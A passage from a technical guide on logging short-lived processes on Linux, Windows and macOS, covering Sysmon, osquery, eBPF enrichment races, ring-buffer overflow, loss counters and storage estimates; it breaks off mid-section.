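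Sysmon records a process's exit as event 5. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* recommends this event for measuring how long processes ran and for identifying short-lived ones. The template in *Event ID 5*, from the log-monitoring vendor EventSentry, includes the time, process GUID, PID, program path and user, but no exit status. An analyst can tell that a command ran for 40 milliseconds but not whether it succeeded. Enabling Windows Security event 4689 as well adds the exit status.

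Sysmon's configuration can exclude events to reduce the volume of the log. Frequent, repetitive commands are the obvious ones to exclude, and many of them are short-lived. According to Microsoft's *How to enable Sysmon*, this line records every process creation, because it excludes nothing:

```
<ProcessCreate onmatch="exclude" />
```

A matching line for `ProcessTerminate` does the same for exits. An investigator who finds no record of a program should check which configuration was active at the time. Sysmon records changes to its configuration as event 16 and its own starts and stops as event 4.

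Commercial security products often store more information about process starts than exits. Microsoft's *DeviceProcessEvents* describes the table that Defender customers search for process activity. The table has dozens of columns about the new process, its parent and its grandparent, but none for exit time or exit status.

### Endpoint Security on macOS

Apple's Endpoint Security framework sends fork, exec and exit events from the macOS kernel to security programs that subscribe to them. Like the process connector, it doesn't keep a log of its own.

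A subscribing program needs an entitlement from Apple, attached to its code signature. The Mac's owner or administrator must also grant it Full Disk Access, a privacy setting. These requirements make it harder to write a quick tracing script than on Linux, so most organisations use an existing product.

*Announcing osquery 5* (2021), by Trail of Bits, a security company that helps maintain osquery, includes sample records that the tool saves. The exec record for a web server includes its path, arguments, environment variables, working directory, user and code-signing identity. The exit record for a file-indexing process includes its path and an exit code of 9, but the command line is empty. An analyst therefore also needs the exec record to see the arguments a short-lived command ran with.

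Endpoint Security replaced OpenBSM, which could also log forks, execs and exits. But OpenBSM's default settings on macOS did not audit program execution or anything done by the root account. Trail of Bits considers Endpoint Security faster and more reliable and writes that it "anecdotally captures more process events", but gives no measurements.

### Snapshots and events in osquery

osquery presents information about a machine as database tables, which administrators read with queries. It has both a snapshot table and event tables for processes.

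The osquery `processes` table lists the processes that exist when the query runs. Querying it every minute produces a series of snapshots, with the same gaps as saved output from ps. For event tables such as `process_events`, osquery collects records between queries and returns them at the next query. A command that runs for 0.2 seconds between two queries will be missing from `processes` but should appear in `process_events`.

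The events available depend on the platform:

| Event table | Platform | Source | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| process_events | Linux | Linux Audit | execs |
| process_events | macOS 10.15 and older | OpenBSM | execs |
| bpf_process_events | Linux 4.18 and newer | eBPF | execs |
| es_process_events | macOS 10.15 and newer | Endpoint Security | forks, execs and exits |
| process_etw_events | Windows | Windows event tracing | starts and exits |

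The newer macOS and Windows tables in osquery include process exits. osquery's older guide, *Process auditing*, stated that `process_events` did not cover exits and that the project had no plans to add them. On Linux, an administrator who wants process lifetimes needs another source.

A sample record in osquery's current guide shows root running `curl google.com`. The parent field is blank, so the record doesn't show what started curl. The event's timestamp is nine seconds before osquery logged it, because the record waited in a buffer for the next query. The `ctime` field holds a date about nine months earlier. It refers to the program file on disk, but an analyst could easily mistake it for the process's creation time.

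Event times in this record and in the Trail of Bits samples are in whole seconds, so subtracting start time from exit time would give a lifetime of zero or one second for a command that ran for 0.2 seconds.

The guide gives a default buffer of 1,000 events and a maximum age of 86,000 seconds, just under a day. A machine that starts 50 programs a second produces 1,000 events in 20 seconds, long before they reach the age limit. If a query runs only once a minute, a buffer capped at 1,000 events can't keep them all. Cisco's *Linux osquery Client Configuration* instead sets limits of 50,000 events and one hour. Defaults can change between versions, and osquery's *Command-line flags* explains how to read the actual values from the `osquery_flags` table.

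An event table can be empty even when processes have run. On Linux, osquery leaves Audit collection off by default, and its guide advises against running auditd alongside it because the two programs compete for the same connection to the kernel. On macOS, the table stays empty if osquery lacks Full Disk Access, and osquery warns about this only when detailed logging is on.

A source can also stop recording either starts or exits after an operating system update. In osquery's support chat, a user named Paul_B reported that the same software recorded both starts and exits on one version of Windows 11 but only exits on the next. This is one person's report, but an administrator can check for the problem after any update by running a harmless command and confirming that both its start and its exit appear in the log.

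### One pipeline in three sources

The Linux build that Gregg traced repeatedly ran this small shell test:

```
echo 'python' | grep ^/ -q && echo y
```

The first part outputs the word "python" and passes it to grep, which checks whether it begins with a slash. It doesn't, so grep exits with status 1 and the final `echo y` never runs.

Gregg's trace has two lines for one run of this test. PID 25753 is a shell that received the whole test as an argument, and PID 25755 is grep. PID 25754 is missing. It almost certainly belonged to a copy of the shell that ran `echo`, which is built in and doesn't require another program.

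The table compares Gregg's exec trace with the records that version 3 process accounting and the process connector would produce for the same run. The exits could occur in a slightly different order.

| What happens | Exec trace | Process accounting | Process connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The build tool forks 25753 | | | fork |
| 25753 loads the shell | shell, with the full test | | exec |
| 25753 forks 25754 | | | fork |
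| 25753 forks 25755 | | | fork |
| 25755 loads grep | grep, with its arguments | | exec |
| 25754 finishes `echo` | | "sh", never called exec, status 0 | exit, status 0 |
| 25755 finishes | | "grep", status 1 | exit, status 1 |
| 25753 finishes | | "sh", status 1 | exit, status 1 |
| **Records** | **2** | **3** | **8** |

Of the three, only the exec trace records the full commands, but it misses one process and all the exit statuses. Process accounting records all three processes and their exit statuses, but the investigator couldn't tell what grep was searching for. The process connector records every step in the process tree but no program names. An eBPF recorder on the three tracepoints could record the same eight events with names and arguments.

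The word "python" appears in the exec trace only because the build tool passed the whole test to a new shell as an argument. If someone had typed the test into an open shell, none of the three sources would contain the word, because the shell would have forked a copy of itself to run `echo` and no exec call would have included the text. Recovering it would require a log of the commands typed into the shell.

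### Matching the source to the need

For short-lived processes on Linux, an eBPF recorder that covers forks, execs and exits is usually the best choice. Audit is a good alternative where the main question is who ran which programs. Process accounting produces so little data that it is worth keeping on alongside either one, as an independent record of exits. On Windows, Sysmon is the better main source, with event 4689 added for exit statuses.

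| Need | Source | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of Linux processes | eBPF on fork, exec and exit | Coverage varies between tools |
| Linux commands and who ran them | Linux Audit | Exec rules omit forks and exits |
| Compact record of Linux exits | Process accounting, version 3 | No arguments, and no record until exit |
| Count and timing of Linux processes | Process connector | No program names or arguments |
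| Windows commands and lifetimes | Sysmon events 1 and 5 | No exit status |
| Windows exit statuses | Events 4688 and 4689 | Matching relies on reusable PIDs |
| macOS commands, lifetimes and exit statuses | Endpoint Security | Requires an approved program to save the events |

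## Capturing a process's details before it exits

Enrichment means adding details such as the path, arguments or parent to a bare event record. With a source such as the process connector, the recorder usually has to look these up in /proc. If the process exits before the lookup, the start record remains, but many of its fields are blank.

### A 5-millisecond process

Suppose a process exits 5 milliseconds after loading its program, and the collector (the part of the recorder that receives events) reads each event 50 milliseconds after the kernel writes it.

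| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | Process 4180 loads curl, and the kernel puts an event with the PID in a buffer |
| 5 ms | The process exits, its parent collects the exit status, and /proc/4180 disappears |
| 50 ms | The collector wakes and reads the event |
| Just after 50 ms | The collector tries to open /proc/4180 and fails |

The record shows that process 4180 started and when, but not that the program was curl, which address it contacted or which user ran it. The container may be missing too, since many tools identify it from the process's entry in /proc.

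If a collector always looks up a process 50 milliseconds after it starts, it misses the details of every process that exits sooner. Many collectors instead empty the buffer at regular intervals, so the delay depends on when the process starts. If the interval is 50 milliseconds, a 5-millisecond process has a 5/50, or 10%, chance of still existing when the collector looks it up. This is the L/T formula for periodic listings, with the collector's interval in place of the polling interval. The event stream records every start, but the details come from a snapshot, so they have the same length bias.

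A faster collector helps only as much as faster polling would. To get the details of 95% of 5-millisecond processes, the collector would have to empty the buffer every 5.3 milliseconds. On a busy machine, it also competes for processor time with the processes it records, so the delay tends to grow when many processes are starting.

### Partial and wrong details

A lookup made after a process exits sometimes returns partial details. If the parent hasn't yet collected the exit status, /proc still has an entry for the zombie, with its name, user and parent PID, but the command line is empty.

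Looking up a process's details late can return wrong ones, which are harder to notice than blank ones. Nakryiko's *BPF ring buffer* gives sample output in which process 3232062 loads sh and then timeout within the same second. A collector that read /proc after the second exec would attach timeout's arguments to the event for sh. A late lookup can also return the PID of an adoptive parent instead of the original one, or the details of an unrelated process that has reused the PID.

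Comparing the start time in /proc with the time of the event will catch most cases of PID reuse. Chromium's *process cache*, part of a security agent for ChromeOS, reads the start time and the parent PID from the same one-line file. The program's name appears in brackets on that line and can itself contain brackets, so the code finds the last closing bracket before counting the fields. A simpler parser could take the wrong number for the parent PID.

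### The warning in the execsnoop manual

One early version of execsnoop could lose details of the short-lived processes it was meant to show. According to Debian's manual page, it received exec events from ftrace, a tracing system built into Linux, and then read the parent PID and arguments from /proc. If it read them too late, it printed "?" for the parent PID and "<?>" for the arguments. The page calls the program "best-effort (a hack)".

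This version is now called execsnoop-proc. Its manual page, Debian's *execsnoop-proc.8*, refers to a newer version that finds the arguments through the processor's registers instead of /proc. According to Debian's *execsnoop(8)*, the newer version shows eight arguments by default and 16 at most, prints "[...]" where the list appears to have been cut short, and gives the parent PID as 0 if it couldn't read it. In the trace where Gregg ran "man ls", for example, an mawk command stops after eight arguments.

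### Copying the details in the kernel

The best remedy is to copy the details while the kernel is still handling the exec call, before the process can exit.

Three Microsoft engineers, Garg, Vasudeva and A V, presented a prototype that works this way at FOSDEM, an annual open-source conference in Brussels. Their *Extracting reliable data for short-lived processes using eBPF for Linux Security Threat* describes an attack in which a script downloads and runs a program that starts several long-running malicious processes and then exits. A recorder that misses the program's details will show the malicious processes but not what created them.

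Garg explains the method in FOSDEM's *extracting reliable data for short lived processes using ebpf for linux* (2025), the captioned recording of the talk:

1. When a process calls exec, an eBPF program copies the available details into a table in kernel memory.
2. When the call finishes, another eBPF program adds the remaining details and puts the combined record in a buffer.
3. A program outside the kernel empties the buffer about once a second.

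If that outside program relied on /proc, a process that lasted 5 milliseconds would have a 0.5% chance of still existing when the program checked. The delay does no harm here because the record is already complete.

Most of the details come from the task structure, the kernel's record of a process or thread. The parent PID is easy to read, but the executable's path takes more work because the kernel stores each file and directory name separately. The eBPF program starts at the executable and climbs to the top of its file system's directory tree, collecting names on the way. It then does the same from the mount point, the directory where that file system is attached. The kernel requires a fixed limit on these loops, so a very deep path may be incomplete.

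The team ran short commands on an idle machine, on one handling many PostgreSQL database queries, and on one compiling OpenSSL, an encryption library. The eBPF records were almost 100% complete in all three cases. Under the PostgreSQL load, /proc supplied no data for almost 30% of the processes. According to the abstract, /proc is about 83% reliable for short-lived processes.

FOSDEM (2025) lists Garg as manager of the platform team for Microsoft Defender for Linux, so he was testing his own team's design. The percentages also depend on the commands and the speed of the /proc reader, and could be much better or worse on another machine. The effect of load is likely to be more general, and testing only on an idle machine would have made /proc look better than it is.

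Garg noted that the method needs Linux 4.18 or later and that someone with enough privileges may be able to tamper with the tables it uses. Linux Audit also copies details during the exec call, but he considers it noisy and a burden on busy servers.

An eBPF tool may still use /proc for some fields. For example, an eBPF version of execsnoop in Android's source repository normally reads the parent PID from the task structure. On some kernel versions this returns 0, so the tool tries /proc instead, but according to a comment in the code, short-lived processes may exit before it can read the value there. It is therefore worth checking where a recorder gets each field.

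### Long and changing arguments

Linux accepts a single argument of up to 128 kilobytes and paths of up to 4,096 bytes. An eBPF program can't reserve that much space for every event, so recorders set lower limits. Nakryiko's example program keeps at most 512 bytes of the path. An intruder who knows the limit can start a command with harmless text and put the important part after the cutoff.

A recorder should mark any field it shortens. Tetragon, an eBPF security monitor, has separate flags for truncated arguments, truncated file names and errors in reading arguments. Reading an argument can fail even while the process still exists, because most eBPF programs can't wait for the kernel to load a page from disk. If the page that holds the argument isn't in memory, the copy fails.

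The accuracy of the recorded arguments also depends on when the recorder copies them. At the start of the exec call, the arguments are still in the old program's memory, where another thread can change them after the recorder copies them. Once exec has succeeded, they are in the new program's memory, so a copy made then shows what the program received. A running program can also overwrite its own arguments, which changes what /proc shows but not an earlier copy.

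### Parents that have already exited

In the FOSDEM example, the downloaded program has exited by the time anyone examines the processes it started. A recorder can keep each process's details in a cache after the process exits. The records of its children can then include the parent's path and arguments as well as its PID.

Caches differ in how long they keep a process. The container security monitor Falco removes each process when it exits, to match the current state of the machine, and its guide warns that ancestors can therefore be missing. Tetragon instead counts references to each entry, according to its Go documentation on pkg.go.dev, so a parent can stay in the cache while other entries still refer to it. By default, Tetragon's cache holds 65,536 processes and is checked for old entries every 30 seconds. More than about 2,200 new processes a second could fill it between two checks.

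A recorder starts with an empty cache, so it has to use /proc for details of processes that are already running. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, another security agent labels each cached process with the source of its details, such as an event or /proc. The documentation includes a warning that entries from /proc may lack some parents. If the recorder saves this label, an investigator can tell which details came from a later lookup.

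For stored data, the parent's own start record can serve the same purpose as a cache. An analyst can find it later by the parent's PID and start time if the recorder saved both.

Tetragon's *Process lifecycle* describes start and exit records that both include the program, its arguments and its user. The repetition takes more storage, but if one record is lost, the other still identifies the command.

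### Container names

A recorder has to look up container names separately, because the kernel doesn't store them. Tuduri (2024), in slides on the monitoring tool Beyla, points out that a PID doesn't map directly to the records of Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The recorder normally has to query the container runtime, the software that starts the containers.

According to Falco's guide, a process event can arrive before Falco has finished looking up the container's name. If the container runtime doesn't respond within 10 seconds, Falco by default stops querying that runtime for the rest of the run, and none of its containers will have names in the log. A safer approach is to save the container's ID with each event and keep a separate list of IDs and names that outlasts the containers.

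### Data attached to a process

An eBPF program can also attach its own data to the kernel's task structure, as the AI agent monitoring system Agent-Warden does. The program might label a process with a job number and copy the label to each child at fork. Every descendant then has the label from the start, even if its parent exits immediately, and PID reuse can't transfer it to an unrelated process. The kernel discards the data along with the task, so the recorder must copy it into the event records.

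According to Brauner (2025), in *[GIT PULL 08/14 for v6.17] vfs pidfs*, Linux 6.17 lets a privileged program outside the kernel attach attributes to a process through a pidfd. Child processes don't inherit these attributes in this first version, although Brauner mentions inheritance as a natural extension. An outside program would therefore have to label each child separately, and a short-lived child could exit before the program labeled it.

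### Process file descriptors

Holding a pidfd doesn't preserve the process's entry in /proc. The process may also exit before a collector that received its PID from an event can open a pidfd.

Recent kernels keep some information about an exited process for holders of its pidfd. Brauner (2025), in *pidfs*, gives the example of systemd's logging service, which may receive a pidfd for a process that has already exited. The logging service needs the process's exit status and its cgroup, a group of processes that usually corresponds to a service or container. Torvalds merged Brauner's solution into Linux 6.15 (*Merge tag 'vfs-6.15-rc1.pidfs'*), which lets a program read both after the process is gone, as long as it keeps the pidfd open.

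In Linux 6.17, a process's exit information also survives if every pidfd for the process is closed and a program later opens a new one. It lasts until the kernel frees its internal record of the PID. The update also fixed a race in which a program could obtain a pidfd for a finished process but get no exit information.

The kernel still saves very little. In Debian's copy of the kernel source file *pidfs.c*, the structure has fields for the cgroup, the exit code and core dumps (copies of a crashed program's memory), but none for the path or arguments. A pidfd opened in time could therefore identify the 5-millisecond curl process's container and show whether the command succeeded, but not what the command was.

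### Hashing a program that may be deleted

A hash of the program file can show whether two machines ran the same program under different names, but calculating it takes time. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a 10-megabyte file takes 10 milliseconds, twice the lifetime of the process in the example. By then, an intruder's script may have deleted the file or replaced it with a harmless one. If the file was replaced, the recorder would save a valid hash of the wrong program.

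While a process is running, the `exe` link in its /proc directory opens the original file, even if someone has deleted its name from the disk. Once the collector has the file open, it can finish hashing after the process exits. But the process may exit before the collector opens the link.

To avoid the race, the system has to make the program wait. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can hash the file before the program runs, and the kernel's fanotify feature can hold an exec until a security program approves it. Both delay the first run of a large program, and a security program that stops responding can block others from starting. If that risk is unacceptable, the recorder can instead save the file's inode number (its identifier on the disk), size and modification time at exec. If any of these differ when the recorder later hashes the file, the file has changed.

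### Events in the wrong order

Before Linux 5.8, eBPF programs normally sent events through a separate buffer for each processor. A short-lived process can fork on one processor, exec on another and exit on a third within a few milliseconds. The collector may then receive the exit event before the exec event. If it removes processes from its cache when they exit, it will have nothing to remove, then add the process when the exec event arrives and keep it indefinitely.

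When each processor has its own buffer, a collector can receive a process's fork, exec and exit events out of order. Nakryiko had this problem in an application that tracked these events, and handling it made the code much more complex. Linux 5.8 introduced a ring buffer that all processors share, which delivers events in the order eBPF programs submit them. The kernel's official documentation, *BPF ring buffer*, gives the order of fork, exec and exit events as a reason for the design. A collector with separate buffers can instead timestamp events in the kernel, hold them briefly and sort them.

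A shared buffer doesn't help when the details come from a different source than the event. In *Fix race condition causing missing audit log entries for rapid commands*, BhargaviGudi (2025) reported this problem in a Kubernetes security tool that combines audit events with details from eBPF. When several commands ran in quick succession, an audit event could arrive before the tool had read the matching eBPF data, and only about 33% of the commands had complete records. The proposed fix looks for the missing details immediately, then after delays of 10 and 50 milliseconds. It raised the figure to 100% in the developer's own manual tests.

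Those retries worked because the eBPF data was held in a buffer. Retrying helps only when the missing information is still available after the process exits. When a reviewer asked whether retrying the container lookup alone would be enough, the developer tried it, and short-lived commands were still missing because their /proc entries were gone.

### Measuring how often details are missing

Missing details can appear as empty fields or as placeholder values. Falco may store an empty string, the text "<NA>" or a default number, while versions of execsnoop use "?", "<?>" or 0. An analyst should convert all of these to one value before counting missing details.

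The next step is to match start and exit records and group the processes by lifetime. Suppose a collector empties its buffer every 50 milliseconds and then reads /proc. If lifetimes are spread evenly within each of the two shorter groups, 1,000 processes might produce these results:

| Time from exec to exit | Processes | Arguments missing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 ms | 100 | 90 | 90% |
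| 10 to 50 ms | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Over 50 ms | 800 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

The records of the shortest processes are poorer than the overall figure of 13% suggests. If the share were about the same in every row, the likely cause would be a configuration problem, such as a missing permission. Some blanks are correct, because a process running outside a container has no container name.

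This comparison needs exit records and timestamps finer than a second. Counters in the recorder need neither and can still reveal a sudden change. Falco, for example, can report how many containers currently have no image name and how often it has failed to find a process in its cache.

A direct test is to run a very short command many times with a different label each time:

```
for i in $(seq 1000); do /bin/true "probe-$i"; done
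```

The full path is necessary because most shells have a built-in `true` that doesn't start a process. A start record without its label has lost its arguments, which is a different fault from a missing start record. If all 1,000 labels are in the log, the actual failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. The administrator should repeat the test while the machine is under its heaviest normal load.

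## When the event stream loses records

A record is lost when an event occurs but never reaches storage. A lost record leaves no information, whereas a start record without arguments still shows that a process ran. Losses occur mainly when events arrive faster than the recorder can handle them, as can happen when a machine starts many short-lived processes at once.

### From the kernel to storage

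An event passes through four places on its way to disk, and the recorder can lose it at any of them.

| Place | What happens there | Usual cause of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | The kernel reaches a tracepoint or audit rule and makes a record | The recorder isn't running, or its rules don't cover the event |
| Buffer | The record waits in kernel memory | The buffer is full |
| Collector | A program outside the kernel reads the record and may add details | The program crashes, or its own queue fills up |
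| Storage | The collector writes to a file, database or remote server | The disk is full, or a size limit removes records before anyone copies them |

Sekar, Kimm and Aich describe this path in *eAudit* for their own eBPF recorder, which logs 80 kinds of system call, from program starts to file reads. Each processor collects records in a small cache. When a cache holds 100 records, the eBPF program copies them as one message into a 16-megabyte buffer that all processors share. Every eighth message wakes the collector, which writes the waiting messages to a file. The eBPF program passes exec records on immediately, without waiting for the cache to fill.

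Records that are still in memory are lost if the machine crashes. Sekar and colleagues found about 355 records waiting in eAudit and 3,479 in sysdig, a widely used tracing tool, while a shell script repeatedly ran a short program. A mail-server test left about 186,000 waiting in sysdig, so a crash could have erased much of the record of what led up to it.

### How quickly a buffer fills

A buffer with room for *B* records, which fills at *a* records a second and drains at *d*, overflows after

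$$t = \frac{B}{a-d}$$

A buffer of 8,192 records, a common limit for Linux Audit's queue, fills in about 1.02 seconds if 20,000 records arrive each second and the collector removes 12,000. From then on, the kernel has to drop 8,000 records a second, or 40% of those arriving. In a 3-second burst, 60,000 records arrive, the collector removes 36,000, and the buffer holds 8,192, so about 15,800 records (26%) are lost.

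At six Audit records per exec, the buffer holds records for only about 1,365 execs, and 20,000 records a second corresponds to about 3,300 execs a second. Gregg's usual rate of fewer than 100 execs a second would produce fewer than 600 records a second, which this collector could handle easily.

Audit may also save some of an exec's records and drop the rest. If it keeps the SYSCALL record but drops the EXECVE record, the log shows that a program started but not its arguments. An analyst could easily mistake the missing arguments for an enrichment failure.

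Loss rates averaged over a long period hide what happens in a burst. If the same machine produces 100 records a second for the rest of the hour, it loses less than 4% of the hour's records. But all the losses fall within the 2 seconds when the machine is starting processes fastest.

### Short-lived processes disappear completely

A long-lived process that loses its start record often still has an exit record. A short-lived process is more likely to lose both, because the two events occur close together.

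Suppose that 20,000 records arrive evenly each second, and the collector empties a buffer of 12,000 records once a second. The buffer fills in 0.6 seconds, and the kernel drops everything for the next 0.4 seconds. If this continues for some time, processes with one start record and one exit record fare as follows:

| Lifetime | Both records saved | One record saved | Neither saved |
|---|---|---|---|
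| 5 milliseconds | 59.5% | 1% | 39.5% |
| Several seconds, varying at random | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The short-lived processes are more than twice as likely as the longer-lived ones to leave no record. They also leave very few unmatched records, so an analyst has little sign that anything is missing. An overloaded event stream is therefore also biased against short-lived processes, though much less than a listing taken every minute.

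### Measured loss

Sekar and colleagues tested recorders on a 12-core machine under seven heavy workloads. Their recorder lost no records, even at about 17 million system calls a second. Sysdig kept up with most of a Linux kernel build, which makes relatively few system calls for the work it does, but it lost more than 95% of the records in its worst test. On the mail-server workload, sysdig lost about 60%, while Tetragon and a similar tool, Tracee, each lost about 90%.

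The eAudit figures come from its own developers, but another group has since repeated the tests. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) compares eAudit with Nitro, the group's own recorder, which signs its records so that an auditor can detect changes. The group also tested QuickLog2, which adds signatures to Linux Audit. They ran each workload with 16 threads on a virtual machine with 36 logical processors and repeated each test 30 times.

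| Workload | Nitro | eAudit | QuickLog2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the Linux kernel | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| Starting a short program repeatedly | 0.14% | 0.16% | 90% |
| Web server | 0.5% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Mail server | 0.4% | 1.9% | 94% |
| Continuous reads and writes | 2.2% | 4.9% | 98% |

eAudit did lose some records here, but it still performed well in a test run by a competing group.

The QuickLog2 column is not a fair measure of ordinary auditd because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, QuickLog2's signing step delays records in the kernel. In single-threaded tests on a smaller machine, Sekar and colleagues found that auditd lost no records because it slowed the workload until it could keep up. The mail-server test took about eight times as long as normal, and the test that repeatedly started programs took about five times as long. When its queue is full, Linux Audit can either delay processes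 or drop their records, so its loss rate depends heavily on how the administrator configures it.

All of these recorders logged file and network activity as well as processes, so they had far more to handle than a process recorder would. *Minding the Gap* (Kimm, Mishra and Sekar) reports 20.6 million events in a web-server test with only 90 processes. The row for repeated program starts is the closest to process recording, and even there most of the records probably concern files. A recorder limited to forks, execs and exits should lose much less on the same machine.

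### Measured overhead

Sekar and colleagues also compared each recorder's CPU time with the workload's. A figure of 100% means that the recorder used as much CPU time as the workload.

| Recorder | Mail server | Starting a short program repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | 4% | 5% |
| CamFlow, a research system | 50% | 39% |
| sysdig | 65% | 57% |
| Tracee | 270% | 184% |
| Tetragon | 694% | 615% |
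| auditd | 900% | 118% |

The figures for recorders that lost many records are too low, because a recorder does less work for a record it drops. Sekar and colleagues suspect that Tetragon's designers did not intend it for continuous logging of system calls. Tetragon's records are large and repeat details such as the parent process's arguments, which makes loss more likely under heavy load.

For the person using the machine, the delay matters more than the processor time. eAudit made the workloads take about 18% longer on average, or 5.8% without the three tests designed to make system calls as fast as possible.

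Ordinary work by an AI agent puts less strain on a recorder. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with and without their eBPF recorder. Over five runs of each task, recording added 4.5% to the time taken to read a code repository, 8.0% to write a small program and 7.7% to compile software. Most of the extra time on the last two tasks came from tracking which files and processes each model request had affected. The paper gives no loss rate, so these times do not show whether the recording was complete.

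### Larger buffers and smaller records

A buffer of 24,000 records would prevent any loss in the 3-second burst above. The records would take about 20 megabytes at 850 bytes each, the average Sekar and colleagues measured for auditd in the mail-server test. A one-minute burst would need room for 480,000 records, or 408 megabytes. The last record would wait 40 seconds for the collector, so alerts would arrive late, and a crash could destroy the whole backlog.

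Any buffer will eventually overflow if records keep arriving faster than the collector can remove them. Sekar and colleagues found that a larger shared buffer reduced loss in short tests but not in longer ones. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation (2023)* reports heavy losses under extreme load even with buffers at their maximum size. The developers of go-audit, an alternative to auditd, write that a larger receive buffer may help but recommend reducing the amount of data.

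A more compact format lets the same buffer hold more records. In the mail-server test, the average record took 17 bytes in eAudit, 175 in sysdig and 850 in auditd. Ignoring buffer overhead, 16 megabytes would hold almost a million of eAudit's records but only about 20,000 of auditd's. When Sekar and colleagues padded eAudit's records to nearly the size of sysdig's, eAudit began to drop data on the 12-core workload.

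Batching reduces the time needed to handle each record. On the 12-core machine, adding a message to the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the collector took 2.9. Doing both for every record would limit the recorder to about 270,000 records a second. With 100 records in each message and one wake-up for every eight messages, the two steps together take about 0.01 microseconds per record. eAudit lost up to 60% of its records without batching and none with at least 18 records per message.

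Zhao and colleagues give a rule for sizing a shared buffer when records move at fixed intervals. Each of their 36 processors sends up to 32 kilobytes to the shared buffer every 0.2 seconds, and the collector reads the buffer once a second, so up to about 5.8 megabytes can accumulate between reads. They set the buffer to 64 megabytes, which leaves a wide margin for delays.

### Filtering in the kernel

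Filtering in the kernel discards unwanted events before they take up space in the buffer. For process recording, the most effective filter usually drops file reads and writes. This does little harm if the recording only needs to show which processes ran, but an investigator can never recover the dropped events.

Filtering also takes time. *Ellipsis (2022)* tested a filter on the control loop of ArduPilot, software that flies drones. On average, the overhead was 7% lower than with plain Linux Audit, because the filter reduced the work that followed. In a test where nothing matched the filter, the overhead was 5% higher. The test was short enough to avoid overflowing the buffer, so dropped records did not distort the timings.

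A version of Nitro discards a record if the same process made the same call with the same arguments within the past second. This removed 88% of records in the stress tests and 50% in more realistic tests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that discarding these records can make the timeline less precise.

Filters that remove duplicate events can lose records of process creation. A shell that starts ten commands may make ten fork calls that differ only in the PIDs they return. A filter that ignores the returned PID could keep one record and discard the other nine, so process events should be exempt from such filters.

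### Separate quotas

When workloads share a buffer, a busy one can cause a quiet one to lose records. If one container produces almost all the records in the 3-second burst and another produces ten a second, both lose about 40% of their records once the buffer is full.

Giving each workload a quota prevents this but leaves space unused. If four workloads have 2,048 places each, the busy container fills its share in about a quarter of a second, even if the other three shares are nearly empty. It then loses about 22,000 records in the burst instead of 15,800. Sekar and colleagues similarly say that buffers divided by processor handle bursts less well than one shared buffer of the same total size. The collector must also read from every share regularly, or the quiet container's share can fill up too.

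Separating records by type is often simpler. If process events have their own buffer, a flood of file reads can't displace them. Bao and colleagues' recorder sends the text of an agent's exchanges with the model through a 64-megabyte buffer and process and file events through another, so a long conversation can't displace the record of a command.

### Making the workload wait

A recorder can also avoid loss by pausing processes until the buffer has room. The log would then be complete, but the 3-second burst would take about 4.3 seconds (44% longer), because the workload could continue only as fast as the collector removed records.

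A delay of that size may be acceptable for a nightly build but not for a web server whose users are waiting. If the collector stops responding, processes on the machine may stop too. Linux Audit limits this risk by dropping the record after a maximum waiting time. An administrator can also configure it to halt the machine if it loses a record, which makes sense only where an incomplete log is worse than an outage.

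For most machines, the best choice is a separate buffer for process events, large enough for the longest burst seen in normal use, that drops records when full and counts how many it dropped. Waiting for space in the buffer is better when the log must be complete and the work can tolerate delays.

### Loss counters

The command `auditctl -s` displays the state of Linux Audit. After the 3-second burst, with waiting turned off, its output might include these lines:

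```
enabled 1
pid 812
backlog_limit 8192
lost 15808
backlog 37
backlog_wait_time 0
```

`auditctl -s` shows `lost`, the number of records the kernel has dropped, and `backlog`, the number now waiting. According to SUSE, the kernel drops records when it runs out of memory, the backlog is full or the rate limit is exceeded. osquery's guide recommends this command for checking that auditing is on and that the PID belongs to the expected collector.

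The counter of lost records is a running total, so one reading can't show when a loss occurred. Saving it every minute narrows the time of each loss to a one-minute window, and the kernel's log may contain a warning with a more exact time. The count doesn't identify the missing processes. It also excludes records lost after the kernel passed them to the collector, for example because the disk was full.

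eBPF recorders count losses in different ways. With the older buffers, one for each processor, the kernel inserts a notice that states how many records it dropped. With the newer shared ring buffer, the attempt to add a record simply fails, and the eBPF program has to count the failure itself. If its developer left that out, the recorder can lose records without any sign of it. An administrator should check that the counter exists before relying on a reading of zero.

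Programs that receive events through a netlink socket, a channel between the kernel and other programs, may log the error "no buffer space available". According to go-audit's developers, this means the collector is reading data more slowly than the system produces it. Even one such message is evidence that records are missing.

### Signs of loss in the records

If nobody saved the counters, an investigator has to look for gaps in the records. Sequence numbers are the most direct evidence. The process connector numbers its messages separately on each processor, so a jump from 4,017 to 4,020 on one processor means two messages are missing.

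Linux Audit numbers its events too, but it assigns the number only after finding room in the queue. Events it drops because the queue is full may therefore leave no gap in the numbering. An unbroken sequence is good evidence against loss only if the recorder assigns the numbers before it can drop anything.

An exit without a start record, or a child whose parent has no record, may also indicate loss, but the missing process may have started before recording began. In a test by Kimm and colleagues on a machine already in use, eAudit had no identifying details for 75 of 190 processes. Most of the 75 were long-lived and already running when the log started. If a process's start time is available and is later than the time recording began, its start record should be in the log.

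Records can also be present but in the wrong order. In the same test, 3% of events were out of order, partly because the clocks of different processors don't agree exactly. A new process can run and produce events before the record of its creation appears. The investigator should therefore sort the events and search a little further on before concluding that a start record is missing. (A fresh listing can fill some of the remaining gaps, but only for processes that are still running.)

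None of these signs reveals a short-lived process that had no children and whose records were all lost. The kernel's count of forks since boot can still show that records are missing, but only if the recorder logs forks. If the count rises by 10,000 in a minute but the log has only 9,200 fork records, including those for new threads, about 800 are missing.

### Storage

An event stream needs storage equal to the average number of records per second multiplied by the average record size and the retention period. If a machine starts ten processes a second and writes a fork, an exec and an exit record for each, at an average of 500 bytes per record, it produces 1.3 gigabytes a day. Keeping those records for 90 days takes about 117 gigabytes.

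For comparison, suppose 300 processes are running at any time and each takes 150 bytes in a listing:

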